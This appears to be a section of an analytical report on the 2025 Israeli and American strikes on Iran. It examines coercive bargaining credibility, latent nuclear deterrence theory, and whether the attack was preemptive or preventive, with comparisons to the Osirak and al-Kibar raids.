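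CSIS gives yet another description of the ultimatum, as a demand that Iran return to negotiations, and writes that it passed without a substantive response. Iran had attended five meetings, which would satisfy that demand but not a demand for a completed deal, and a sixth was already scheduled. According to Iran International, Oman's foreign minister confirmed on 12 June that the two sides would meet in Muscat on Sunday, 15 June. Witkoff expected to hear Iran's response to the latest American proposal there.

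### What Tehran believed that week

There were many warnings. Trump said on a podcast that he was "much less confident of a deal being made", and on 11 June CBS News reported that Israel might attack soon, according to NIAC's *Timeline*. The United States began moving diplomats and military families out of the region. On 12 June Trump said that an Israeli attack "could very well happen", but that he did not want one because it "would blow it".

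Iranian leaders took the threat seriously but misjudged when Israel would carry it out. Fassihi's New York Times report, *A miscalculation by Iran led to Israeli strikes’ extensive toll, officials say*, draws on interviews with half a dozen senior officials and two members of the Revolutionary Guards. It found that the leaders had spent more than a week planning for an attack in case the talks failed, but never expected one before that Sunday's talks in Muscat. They dismissed reports of an imminent strike as Israeli propaganda meant to extract concessions there. Commanders stayed out of their safe houses, and the head of the Guards' missile force was killed with his senior staff at a meeting they had been told not to hold.

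So these officials expected a high chance of attack if diplomacy collapsed and almost none while it continued. Years of threats that were partly bargaining tactics had made it easy to dismiss the real warnings as more bargaining, and the Sunday meeting seemed to confirm that view.

### Signal or cover

Talks backed by a threat can show the target that it has a way out, but they can also keep it from taking shelter. Dennis Ross, a former American negotiator, told the Wall Street Journal that Witkoff's mission had been "a major contributor to the surprise".

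Some Israeli officials claim that this was the plan. Berman, in *How an Israeli-American deception campaign lulled Iran*, quotes one who said that Trump had known of the operation since Netanyahu decided on it on Monday, 9 June, and "played the game together with Israel". The official said an Israeli television report that Trump had told Netanyahu that day to drop the idea of an attack was false. Netanyahu's office also announced that two senior officials would fly to meet Witkoff before Sunday's talks, though nobody intended to make the trip. Middle East Eye's *US and Israel 'planted' media leaks alleging tensions before Iran attack* relays a similar, later account from the Washington Post.

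Michael Doran of the Hudson Institute rejects the idea of an elaborate trick, arguing in *The Ultimate Deception* that Trump and Netanyahu "simply said what they meant". Trump had spoken of a deadline and of force. But the day before the attack he also said that he did not want Israel to go in, which does not fit Doran's argument well unless Israel acted against Trump's wishes.

The officials' statements do not establish how much Trump had agreed to. Rubio called the attack unilateral on the first night, when saying so might keep Iran from firing at American bases. RBC-Ukraine's *'I was in charge for that'* reports that in November, when the risk had passed, Trump said "I was very much in charge of that." Israeli officials who described a joint ruse had reason to make the alliance look close. Aaron David Miller, another former American negotiator, took a middle position in the Wall Street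 Journal's report, saying that Trump had given Israel a "plausible denial green light".

The talks were probably sincere at first but had become cover for an attack by the end. In April, Trump blocked an attack that Israel wanted to make, for the sake of the talks. By 12 June, his officials were telling reporters that Israel was ready to strike within days, but they kept the Sunday meeting on the schedule.

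The evidence about the following week is much stronger. On 19 June the White House announced that Trump would decide on American strikes "within the next two weeks", citing a substantial chance of negotiations. The New York Times found that this announcement was "almost entirely a deception". Trump ordered the strikes less than thirty hours after it.

### What a believable promise requires

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the modern theory of coercion, held that violence works as a threat only if it is "avoidable by accommodation". A gunman who calls "stop or I'll shoot" is also promising not to shoot someone who stops. Schelling noticed this with his own children, who ignored his anger once they saw he was "mad already".

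Pauly builds on this with what he calls the assurance dilemma, in which the steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the promise less believable. Suppose a threatener moves troops and bombers into position, with the same invented gains and losses as above. This raises q from 0.6 to 0.7, but it also raises r from 0.3 to 0.6 by persuading the target that war may come anyway. Before the deployment, the comparison is 6 against 4 and the target stops. Afterward, it is 2 against 3 and the target goes on. If r had risen only to 0.5, the comparison would have been 4 against 3 and the target would still have stopped.

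Pauly gives several reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies. The threatener may be negotiating only for show, having already decided to attack, as Japan did in 1941. It may have tied the same punishment to several demands, so that yielding on one does not remove the threat. Another enemy may strike independently. Or the concession may reveal past offenses and invite new demands.

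In Pauly's account of the 2015 deal, American negotiators reduced these fears by confining the talks to the nuclear program, leaving out missiles and militias, and by separating the sanctions that a nuclear deal would lift from the rest. He also points out that Iran began to bargain seriously only after the danger of an Israeli attack had passed, which is hard to explain if threats alone made Iran negotiate. But Iran was also under the harshest sanctions at the time, which helped shrink its economy by 9% between 2012 and 2014, so the timing alone does not show that the promise mattered more than the pressure.

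By these standards, the American position in 2025 was poor. Rubio's demands covered missiles and militias as well as enrichment. Israel was outside the talks and had its own plans. Trump had already left one nuclear deal while Iran was complying with it, and Khamenei cited that in February as his reason for distrusting another. Pauly mentions survey experiments in which Cebul and colleagues found that a record of breaking bargains makes later assurances less believable.

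Iran had some reason to expect that complying would keep it safe. Nobody bombed its enrichment plants while it kept to the 2015 deal, and when the United States abandoned that deal, Iran lost its sanctions relief but kept its centrifuges. Trump could also hold Israel back when he wanted to, as he did in April 2025 and again on 24 June, after the ceasefire, when Netanyahu called off a large attack on Tehran at his request and hit only a radar site. An agreement with Washington would probably have protected Iran for some time. It is much less clear that the protection would have outlasted Trump's interest in it, or that it would have covered sabotage and assassination by Israel.

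### The terms Iran refused

Defenders of the strikes answer that Iran never tested the offer. CSIS stresses that Iran dismissed an American proposal that spring. Middle East Eye, citing the Washington Post, reports that the United States sent final terms after Israel's attack and before the American one. Iran would stop funding Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, and would replace Fordow and other plants with facilities that could not enrich uranium. In return, the United States would lift all sanctions. An attack after Iran had accepted would have shown publicly that the promise was worthless, but Iran refused, so nobody can say how the United States would have behaved.

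This is a fair objection, but the test would have required Iran to dismantle plants and end alliances that it could not quickly restore, whereas the United States could reimpose sanctions with a signature and send bombers back within days. A less risky test would have started with steps that both sides could reverse, as the interim agreement of 2013 did. Iran gained access to about $7 billion of its frozen money and in exchange limited its enrichment while talks went on. Whether Iran would have accepted something similar in 2025 is unknown, because Israel attacked before Iran could answer in Muscat.

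Iran also valued enrichment so highly that it might have refused even a fully believable promise. In July 2025 its deputy foreign minister, Majid Takht-Ravanchi, asked the United States to convince Iran that it would not use force during negotiations. He said in the same interview that Iran would not stop enriching, though it would discuss the level and the capacity. This suggests that a better assurance could have helped secure a cap on enrichment, but probably not the complete halt that Witkoff demanded.

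The attack of February 2026 made the promise even harder to believe because it came two days after the two sides tentatively agreed in Geneva to keep talking. By March, Iranian officials were telling mediators that Trump had tricked them twice, according to Axios' *Iran suspects Trump's peace talk push is another trick* (2026). Trump's advisers saw the American reinforcements then heading to the region as proof that he was serious about a deal, but the Iranians suspected that the new offer of talks was another trick.

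The memorandum that Trump and Pezeshkian signed that June set another sixty-day period for negotiations. By the time it ended in August, the war had resumed and Iran no longer considered the date relevant, according to Gulf News' *Trump’s 60-day Iran deadline expires. The war goes on*.

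## Why Iran's ability to build a bomb did not protect it

Iran also issued threats, hoping to make Israel and the United States expect that an attack would bring retaliation by its allied militias, a barrage of missiles and eventually an Iranian nuclear weapon. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president, said in 2005 that once Iran had mastered enrichment, its neighbors would see that "to dare to attack Iran would be foolhardy." Israel attacked in 2025 even though Iran could by then make bomb material within days.

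### How an unbuilt weapon is supposed to deter

Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, calls this strategy latent nuclear deterrence. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann 2024) gives the example of a Yugoslav general who warned in 1977 that whether his country would start making a bomb "depends least of all on Yugoslavia." Other countries could prevent a Yugoslav bomb by leaving Yugoslavia in peace.

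The threat comes in three versions:

- In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to build a weapon if someone attacks it. Possession is the punishment, because a nuclear-armed rival is harder to invade or coerce.
- In deterrence by delayed attack, it threatens to build a weapon and then use it against the attacker.
- In deterrence by doubt, it lets its rivals wonder whether it already has one. The American commander in the 1991 Gulf War feared that Iraq might have a crude device, though the United States attacked all the same.

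An unbuilt weapon deters less reliably than a finished one. An attacker may expect to destroy the program before the bomb is ready, or may care little about a danger years away. The state making the threat also risks sanctions and isolation if it builds a bomb, and threatening to build one can provoke an attack. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking a rival's nuclear plants.

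Fuhrmann argues that three conditions make deterrence more likely to work. The state should be known to have the means to make fissile material, the weapons-grade uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. The stakes should be high enough to justify building a bomb. And the state should show restraint, so that its rivals believe it will not build one if they leave it alone. Without that belief, deterrence by proliferation fails, because a rival who expects a bomb anyway has little reason to hold back.

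His evidence includes twenty case studies and a database of nuclear programs from 1939 to 2012, according to SMA's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), which summarizes a talk he gave to an American defense research program. He found that states with this technology and a restrained program faced fewer crises, and that their rivals' policies were closer to their own. States openly pursuing a bomb risked preventive strikes.

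Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, thinks nuclear latency gives a state the most leverage when it can make fissile material but has not gone much further. If it has less capability, its threats are hard to believe, and if it has more, rivals doubt its promises of restraint. Volpe was writing mainly about compellence, but he suggested that deterrence might suffer from the same problem. Fuhrmann replies that a shorter path to a bomb helps as long as the state can still reassure its rivals. They agree that reassurance matters, but disagree about whether a state on the threshold can provide it.

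Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark are more skeptical, concluding from their own analysis that "latency by itself provides few security benefits" and that it makes preventive pressure more likely. Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach had earlier found that latent states were less often the targets of disputes. Fuhrmann now considers neither study a fair test, because neither separated the states that met his conditions from those that did not.

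A simple inequality shows where these scholars differ. An attacker holds back if

(a − s) × H + R > B

Here a is the chance that the threshold state builds a bomb after an attack, and s is the chance that it builds one if left alone. H is the harm that a bomb would do to the attacker, R is the cost of ordinary retaliation, and B is whatever else the attacker gains. Fissile material and high stakes raise a, while restraint lowers s. Volpe worries that beyond some point, further progress raises s more than a. Once s is larger than a, the nuclear program is a reason to attack.

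### An apparent asset, October 2023 to spring 2024

*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Brewer's study in the Texas National Security Review, tests these ideas on the case of Iran from Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 to Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Brewer asks how Iran tried to use its nuclear option, whether its leaders saw the program as an asset or a liability, and whether the program changed what Iran's enemies did. He draws on Iranian statements and technical steps, press reports, published American intelligence assessments and his own conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials. Where Israel or the United States held back, he considers whether fear of an Iranian bomb explains their restraint better than other motives do.

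Brewer acknowledges that his method has limits. Iran's leaders did not all think alike, and he could not see their deliberations. He infers their confidence from what they said and did, which may have been meant for several audiences.

Iran's nuclear program seemed to help protect it in the first months of the crisis. Militias allied with Iran attacked American forces 19 times in ten days before the United States first struck back, in late October 2023. By early February, they had carried out more than 170 attacks. The Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, fired on ships for nearly two months before American forces retaliated. The United States declined to censure Iran at the IAEA in November 2023 and March 2024, and persuaded its European partners not to either. A Western diplomat said before the March meeting that it was "too dangerous to do anything that could be construed as a wrong signal."

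Iranian officials saw this as a success. In January 2024 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, was asked on television whether it was time to build nuclear weapons. He answered that Iran did not need to, saying, "I think we have achieved such deterrence." A month later his predecessor, Ali Akbar Salehi, compared a bomb to a car and said Iran had already made the engine and the gearbox.

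The nuclear program explains only part of the American restraint. The Biden administration wanted to keep the war in Gaza from spreading and still hoped to bring Israel and Saudi Arabia together. It also needed time to move forces into the region, and some officials doubted that an IAEA censure would make Iran retreat. Washington mostly feared that Iran would respond to a censure by enriching more uranium, a smaller step than building a bomb.

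The restraint did not last. American forces struck back hard after a militia killed three American soldiers in January 2024. That June, the IAEA's board censured Iran because the Europeans had decided to go ahead with or without American support. Brewer finds no point at which Iran's ability to build a bomb deterred Israel.

### Threats that peaked and then faded

On 1 April 2024 Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Damascus and killed seven Revolutionary Guards officers. Iran responded on 13 April with more than 300 missiles and drones, its first direct attack on Israel. Iran's top general announced a "new equation" in which Iran would respond to any attack on its interests.

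The results did not support that claim. Many missiles failed to launch. Israel, the United States and Arab partners shot down most of the rest, and the missiles that landed were less accurate than expected. Iran had signaled the attack in advance and sent slow drones first, which gave the defenders time to prepare. In Brewer's view, Iran never escaped the dilemma that a weak response would invite further attacks, but a strong one might start a war that Iran would lose.

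While Iran waited for Israel's reply, its officials began to threaten openly to build a bomb. They spoke of changing Iran's nuclear doctrine, which meant abandoning Khamenei's fatwa, a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. The Revolutionary Guards general responsible for protecting the nuclear sites said that Israeli threats against them could lead to such a change, and Iranian news agencies spread his remark. In May, Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said that if Iran's existence were threatened there would be "no choice but to change our military doctrine." Iran had previously threatened only to expand the program, without mentioning a weapon.

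Israel replied on 19 April by destroying air-defense equipment near a nuclear site, but it did not strike the site itself. Grossi visited Iran in May and found officials pleased that others were taking them seriously as a nuclear and missile power. They may have concluded that the threats had worked.

Over the next six months Israel removed much of what made attacking Iran dangerous. Iran had kept Hezbollah, its strongest ally, partly out of the Gaza war so that the group could retaliate if anyone attacked Iran. On 30 July Israel killed Hezbollah's top military commander in Beirut. In September it set off explosives hidden in the group's pagers and walkie-talkies, injuring thousands. An air campaign over the following two weeks killed the rest of Hezbollah's leadership, including its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and destroyed about two thirds of the group's rockets and missiles.

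Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October, compared with about 120 in April. It gave less warning and used no drones, so more missiles got through, but they were too inaccurate to do much damage. According to Iranian officials, the attack was more about saving face with allies than about deterring Israel. After Israel struck back on 26 October, an American official described Iran as "essentially naked." The strikes had destroyed the last of Iran's S-300 batteries, its best air defenses. They had also destroyed 12 machines for mixing solid missile fuel, which severely limited Iran's ability to make new missiles.

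In the weeks between Iran's missile attack and Israel's reply, the nuclear sites were in more danger than they had been in April, yet Iran's threats to build a bomb almost stopped. Only 39 of the 290 members of parliament called for a change of doctrine. Eslami played down leaving the Nonproliferation Treaty, noting that parliament would first have to pass a law and that a 90-day negotiating period would follow. Brewer infers that Iran's leaders had come to believe the threats invited an attack.

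This is his best evidence that the program had become a liability, since a government that trusted a threat would have repeated it when the danger was greatest. But President Ebrahim Raisi had died in a helicopter crash in May, and his successor, Pezeshkian, was more moderate and wanted talks, which may explain some of the quieter tone. And Kharrazi did repeat the threat in early November, after Israel had struck.

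### Weakness, nuclear progress and the decision to strike

As its militias and missiles lost their value, Iran relied more on its nuclear option. It installed more advanced centrifuges and enlarged its stock of highly enriched uranium, while its scientists quietly did research useful for a weapon. These steps brought Iran closer to a bomb, but they also made Israel and the United States more afraid that it would build one no matter what the two countries did. The loss of air defenses also left the nuclear sites easier to bomb. Brewer describes a vicious cycle in which weakness pushed Iran toward the bomb, and its progress gave its enemies more reason to strike while it was still weak.

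The inequality shows how the two changes can combine. Suppose that H is 50, B is 5 and a is 0.3, all invented numbers.

| Iran's position | Chance of a bomb if left alone (s) | Cost of retaliation (R) | (a − s) × H + R | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest program, strong militias and missiles | 0.1 | 15 | 25 | Holds back |
| Advanced program, strong militias and missiles | 0.4 | 15 | 10 | Holds back |
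| Modest program, weak militias and missiles | 0.1 | 3 | 13 | Holds back |
| Advanced program, weak militias and missiles | 0.4 | 3 | −2 | Attacks |

With these numbers, an attack requires both changes. If B were 15 instead of 5, either change alone would be enough. Israel became more willing to take risks after 7 October 2023, and it had targets in Iran besides the nuclear program, so its B had probably risen.

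In *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (2026), a Texas National Security Review interview, Brewer was asked whether Iran's growing nuclear capability had caused its security to decline. He answered that "a lot of it is correlation." Israel's war with Hezbollah weakened Iran for reasons that had little to do with enrichment. But Brewer does claim that Iran's nuclear advances heightened Israeli and American fears and so contributed to the attack of June 2025. The other factors he lists are Iran's approaching ability to mass-produce ballistic missiles, Trump's consent, and Israel's confidence that it would detect a dash for the bomb in time.

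That claim is well supported, but whether Iran would have been safer with a smaller program is less clear. Israel might have gone to war over Iran's missiles alone, since its largest attack on Iran in 2024 concentrated on missile production and air defenses.

Israel spared Iran's enrichment plants in October 2024, even though Hezbollah could no longer retaliate effectively. A defender of latent deterrence could argue that Israel may have feared driving Iran to build a bomb. Brewer thinks American pressure is a better explanation, because Israel bombed the plants eight months later, when Iran was closer to a bomb and a new American president allowed the attack. But the Biden administration may have applied that pressure partly to avoid an Iranian decision to build a weapon. If so, Iran's ability to build a bomb restrained Israel indirectly, for as long as Washington worried about it.

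### Whether the case refutes Fuhrmann

Brewer considers Iran a strong test of Fuhrmann's theory because Iran seemed to meet all three conditions and deterrence still failed. Fuhrmann, however, says only that the conditions raise the odds of success. Suppose his view implies that one in ten states in Iran's position would suffer a major attack, and the skeptics' view implies that three in ten would. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should raise the probability of the skeptics' view from 50% to 75% after one such attack, which is a substantial shift but far from enough to refute Fuhrmann's theory.

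Iran was also an unusual case, because few threshold states face an enemy as determined as Israel or one that has penetrated their programs so deeply. Brewer himself doubts that this kind of intelligence access could be repeated elsewhere.

Whether Iran met the restraint condition depends on how restraint is defined. Two months before the attack, Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, counted a program as unrestrained only if the leadership had decided to build a bomb, made it a high priority with broad domestic support, and did not intend to turn back. American intelligence believed that Khamenei had made no such decision, so Iran was restrained by this definition. Brewer therefore thinks its deterrent should have worked.

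But the same article warned that some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was determined to build a bomb. Fuhrmann wrote that this belief ruled out deterrence by proliferation and encouraged calls for preventive attack. If the theory requires rivals to believe that a country is showing restraint, Iran did not meet that condition, and the attack fits the theory. Fuhrmann raised this problem before the attack, so the explanation was not invented afterward. But it makes the theory harder to use, because a government has less control over its enemies' beliefs than over its own decisions, and outsiders may not learn of those beliefs until an attack.

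Fuhrmann thought Iran could still deter by delayed attack or by doubt if it convinced its enemies that enough of the program would survive a first strike. Neither method worked. Israel seems to have been confident that Iran had no weapon, which left little room for doubt. Some of the uranium probably survived, but Israel and the United States were willing to attack just to delay the program.

Volpe's argument fits the record better. In *The North Korean Way of Proliferation*, Narang and Vaddi (2025) credit Iran's hedging with helping to win sanctions relief in 2015, when Iran was months away from having enough material for a bomb. By 2025 it was days away, but it got no such deal. Brewer explains that as the program advanced, the United States asked for stricter limits and closer inspection than Iran's leaders could accept politically at home. Mehta and Whitlark were also right to say "by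 itself", because Iran's ability to build a bomb gave it little protection once its militias and missiles had failed.

### Whether another course would have been safer

Some Iranians think Iran should already have built a bomb. In October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei and former defense minister, said that if he could return to the 1990s, he would support building one. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (Zimmt 2026) describes his remark and the wider debate in Iran.

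In June 2025 a dash for a bomb would still have taken Iran some months. Israel expected to detect it and would have had time to bomb. Iran reportedly took a smaller step in late 2024 or early 2025, when it began to explore a quicker route to a crude device. Brewer says that Iran's growing work on weaponization became a key factor in Israel's decision to attack. A dash would have had a better chance before September 2024, while Hezbollah could still threaten Israeli cities, but inspectors were visiting the enrichment plants at that time and might have noticed within weeks.

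A finished arsenal would have offered more protection. Narang and Vaddi contrast Iran with North Korea, which made steady progress toward a bomb, used talks to stall and endured the sanctions. But their comparison leaves out countries that tried and failed, such as Iraq and Syria, whose reactors Israel bombed before either had a weapon. North Korea could also shell Seoul with conventional artillery while it worked on its bomb, and Iran lost its nearest equivalent when Israel crippled Hezbollah.

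Even a finished weapon offers limited protection. An article in the Iranian newspaper Vatan-e Emrooz in October 2024 noted that Israel's nuclear weapons had not stopped Iran from firing missiles at it twice that year. RUSI's *Will Iran Get the Bomb?* similarly argues that a nuclear weapon is "not the same as a credible nuclear deterrent." A country with one or two untested devices must still be able to deliver them and protect them from a first strike. An Iranian arsenal might have discouraged an attempt to overthrow the government, but probably not assassinations or attacks on Iran's allies. Zimmt cautions that some Iranian officials who voice such doubts may be hiding an intention to build a bomb.

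Iran could also have stayed further from the threshold. Brewer suggests that other governments may conclude that Iran hedged too openly, by enriching to 60% and obstructing inspectors. A state that hedged more quietly would build enrichment plants but stop well below 60%. Iran came closest to this approach under the 2015 deal, when nobody bombed its enrichment plants. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, still regards Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as well placed to benefit from latency. But all three are American allies, so their safety is weak evidence of what latency would do for a country without such protection.

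Zimmt reports that since the 2026 war, some in Tehran have come to think that control of the Strait of Hormuz may be a more important asset than the nuclear option. Iran can disrupt shipping there as soon as an attack begins, but it would need months to turn its uranium into a weapon.

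## Whether the June 2025 attack was preemptive or preventive

The Israeli military called its attack of 13 June 2025 "preemptive." A preemptive strike forestalls an attack that the other side is about to make, while a preventive strike forestalls a danger that may arise later. Iran had no nuclear weapon at the time, so the label fits only if Iran was about to attack by other means, or if a bomb that does not yet exist can count as an imminent threat.

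### Israel's case for urgency

In *Operation Rising Lion* (Netanyahu, 2025), the speech announcing the attack, the prime minister said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs and that in recent months it had begun, for the first time, to turn that uranium into weapons. He estimated that a finished weapon was between a few months and a year away.

Netanyahu was also worried about Iran's conventional missiles. Levitt reports that Iran had about 2,500 ballistic missiles when the war began, and that Israeli intelligence expected it to have some 8,000 within two years. In *Statement by Ambassador Daniel Meron*, Israel's ambassador in Geneva spoke of 10,000 new missiles in three years and 20,000 in six. These figures imply that Iran would make roughly 230 to 280 missiles a month. Israel had bombed Iran's machines for mixing missile fuel in October 2024, but its intelligence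 services later concluded that production had quickly resumed. Netanyahu compared the missiles' combined explosive power to 10,000 tons of TNT, aimed at a country no bigger than New Jersey.

Four days into the war, Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar made Israel's formal case for the attack in a letter to the UN Security Council, which Israel's ambassador forwarded as *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon, 2025). Sa'ar wrote that the attack followed "a critical development" in Iran's weapons program, but did not say what the development was. According to press reports cited in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, Israel had learned that Iran was preparing to test the assembly of a weapon under cover of the nuclear talks.

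American intelligence disagreed. In March 2025, 18 agencies collectively judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not ordered one, according to *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared* (Gabbard, 2025). Gabbard also warned that Iranians were breaking a decades-old taboo on discussing nuclear weapons in public, which was probably emboldening officials who wanted them. She said Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons.

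Her testimony was eleven weeks old when Israel attacked, so new intelligence could have made it out of date. But as late as 10 June, General Michael Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, told Congress that Khamenei had not made the final decision. Even CSIS, in its defense of the American strikes, wrote afterward that he probably had not.

Much of the public argument mixed up estimates of different things.

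| What the estimate measured | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | Probably less than a week | US Defense Intelligence Agency, May 2025 |
| Time to make weapons-grade uranium for up to ten bombs | Three weeks | Kurilla, 10 June |
| Time to produce a nuclear weapon | A few months to a year | Netanyahu, 13 June |
| Time to produce 10,000 more missiles | Three years | Sa'ar, 17 June |
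| Whether Iran had decided to build a bomb | It had not | Gabbard, 25 March; Kurilla, 10 June |

The shortest timelines are for enriching uranium, which Iran could not have used in an attack until it had built a weapon. Netanyahu himself estimated that building one would take at least a few months.

### A crossed line, a near danger or a passing chance

A government may attack because its rival has crossed a red line, because a danger is close, or because it has a chance that will not last. Israeli and American officials have given all three reasons, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

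The case that Iran triggered the attack by crossing a line is weak, because Iran had not crossed any new declared limit. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, but Israel had originally planned to strike in May, and Levitt reports that American and Israeli officers had drafted joint options by mid-February. Secret weapons research may have crossed a line that mattered to Israel, but Iran could not have learned from any public statement how much research would bring an attack.

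Israel's attack could have been preemptive if Iran posed an imminent threat, whether nuclear or conventional. Sa'ar wrote that Israel had acted partly to thwart "imminent" missile and proxy attacks, and Israel's UN ambassador said there were signs that Iran was planning an attack on several fronts. The public evidence for such a plan is thin. In February an Iranian general promised another missile attack "at the right time" but gave no date. In May the army's commander threatened a "decisive strike," but on the condition that Israel made another mistake. Israel's first strikes also killed the head of Iran's missile force together with his senior staff, and a government about to launch an offensive would probably have protected them better.

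The better argument for calling the danger imminent is that outsiders might miss the last steps of building a weapon, and Iran could then store the finished bomb in a tunnel that Israel could not destroy. Israel's last chance to prevent a nuclear attack would therefore come well before Iran was ready to launch one. This is a serious argument, but it changes the meaning of "imminent" from little time left before an attack to little time left to stop one.

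The evidence that there was a temporary opportunity to strike is much stronger. Iran's air defenses and Hezbollah were badly weakened, Iran was likely to rebuild, and Trump's deadline for a deal had just run out. Israel's defense minister, Israel Katz, said Iran was "more exposed than ever to strikes on its nuclear facilities." CSIS wrote of the American decision that "There may never have been a better time."

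When Israeli officials spoke of a "last window of opportunity," they combined the nuclear danger with the chance to strike while Iran's air defenses were damaged. The first window would have closed when Iran hid a finished bomb. The second would have closed when Iran repaired its air defenses, even if it had done no further nuclear work.

The attack was therefore preventive, and Israel timed it to exploit Iran's weakness. Netanyahu came close to calling it preventive when he described his decision as one "to thwart a danger before it is fully materialized." Berenji also calls it a preventive war, because Israel attacked while Iran was weak instead of waiting for it to become stronger. Calling it preventive does not settle whether it was wise. Iran's weakness alone would not have led anyone to bomb its enrichment plants; Israel also feared the nuclear program, and Iran had given it reasons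 to.

The timing matters for deterrence because compliance would not have removed the opportunity to attack Iran. Iran could have stopped short of a red line, or diluted its uranium to make the nuclear danger less urgent, but neither step would have restored its air defenses or Hezbollah's rockets. If a state that threatens force attacks whenever the risk of attacking falls, its target learns to repair its defenses and bury its facilities deeper, and the threatening state may treat those preparations as a reason to attack sooner.

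Compliance might still have helped in June 2025 by giving Trump a strong reason to restrain Israel again, even though Iran's air defenses were in ruins.

### A model of preventive war

Theories of preventive war usually begin with a state that expects to grow weaker relative to a rival and so may prefer to fight now rather than bargain later from a worse position. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, such as a weapons program, which a government can choose not to make. A threat of war may therefore prevent the shift.

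In their model, a state will fight to stop a rival's weapons program if the expected shift in power is large compared with the cost of war. Whether war occurs then depends on how well the state can see the rival's investment in the program. If the state can see it perfectly, the rival knows that investing would bring an attack and does not invest, so there is no war. If the investment can stay hidden, the rival may be tempted to finish a weapon in secret and reveal it as a fait accompli. The state knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

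A simplified version shows why such wars can be mistaken. Let S be the harm that the rival's bomb would do to the attacker, C the cost of a strike, and b the chance that the rival is secretly building a bomb. If a strike would certainly stop the bomb, attacking pays when

b × S > C

With invented values of 40 for S and 8 for C, a strike is worthwhile once b passes 20%. If a government's estimates are accurate and it strikes whenever b is just above that level, about four out of five of its strikes will hit countries that were not building a bomb. If C falls to 4, the threshold drops to 10%, and about nine out of ten strikes will hit such countries. Debs and Monteiro find the same pattern in their full model, where more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

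In the model, the target's own choices keep it under suspicion. If it never built in secret, the attacker would have no need to strike without proof. But without the threat of such a strike, the target would be more tempted to build in secret. The target therefore sometimes risks building in secret, the attacker sometimes risks striking without proof, and neither can predict when the other will.

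Iran's uranium enrichment was visible, but its weapons research and Khamenei's intentions were hidden. Iran openly raised its enrichment level for years without being bombed, which seems to contradict the model's prediction that visible investments lead to neither arming nor war. The model can explain this if a strike before late 2024 would have been too harmful to Israel and the United States for the threat to be believable, or if they thought the real shift in power would come only with a finished weapon.

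By June 2025 Israel had less to lose from a strike, and reports of weapons research had raised its suspicion. Both changes made an attack more likely. In the model, Israel could choose to attack even if the American intelligence judgment was correct. With the first set of numbers above, an Israeli leader who thought it 75% likely that Iran was not building a bomb could still find a strike worthwhile. In that case Israel and the United States would have disagreed more about how much risk to accept than about the evidence.

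The attack fits the model's description of a mistaken preventive war if Gabbard was right, but not if Iran had secretly decided to build a bomb, and the public evidence does not settle which is true. The simple inequality also overstates the value of a strike because it assumes that bombing removes the danger for good. A strike that only delays the program is worth less, and one that makes the target more determined to get a bomb could be worth nothing.

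### The raids on Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s and six F-15s took off to destroy Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor outside Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium, which can be used in a bomb instead of weapons-grade uranium. It chose a Sunday because it believed the French technicians would be at home, according to The Jerusalem Post. Israel argued then, too, that its chance to strike would soon pass, because bombing the reactor once it was running would spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

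American officials doubted some of the Israeli intelligence. They found no evidence of the "secret bunker" for weapons work that Israel described beneath the reactor, according to The Independent (2021). President Ronald Reagan suspended some arms sales to Israel and cooperated with Iraq on a UN resolution condemning the raid. Begin defended the raid by invoking the Holocaust. The Begin doctrine, which came out of the raid, draws the line at developing weapons of mass destruction, well before any attack with them, so it is preventive even when Israeli leaders call the resulting strikes preemptive.

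According to the University of Southern California's Dornsife College, Israel claimed that its 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor had set Iraq's nuclear program back by at least a decade, and many Western officials who had first condemned the raid later counted it as a success. Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had no nuclear bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

The Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer challenged this view with sources that became available after the 2003 invasion. Her *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that the raid triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before and forced Iraq onto a harder, slower technical route. Iraq ran the new program very inefficiently, but within a decade it was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. According to *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* in The National Interest, she also found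 that the earlier program had been drifting and that Osirak was poorly suited to making bombs.

Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor probably closed the plutonium route to a bomb, but it also seems to have turned a vague interest in weapons into a determined effort. Whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb overall depends on what Saddam Hussein would have done with an intact reactor. The raid sped Iraq up if the program would otherwise have continued without a firm decision to build a bomb, but it probably slowed Iraq down if he would have made that decision anyway.

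In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and did not retaliate, and it is not known to have tried to replace it. Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack until 2018, and its silence may have made it easier for the Syrian government to let the matter drop. By contrast, Israel announced its 2025 attack on Iran within hours.

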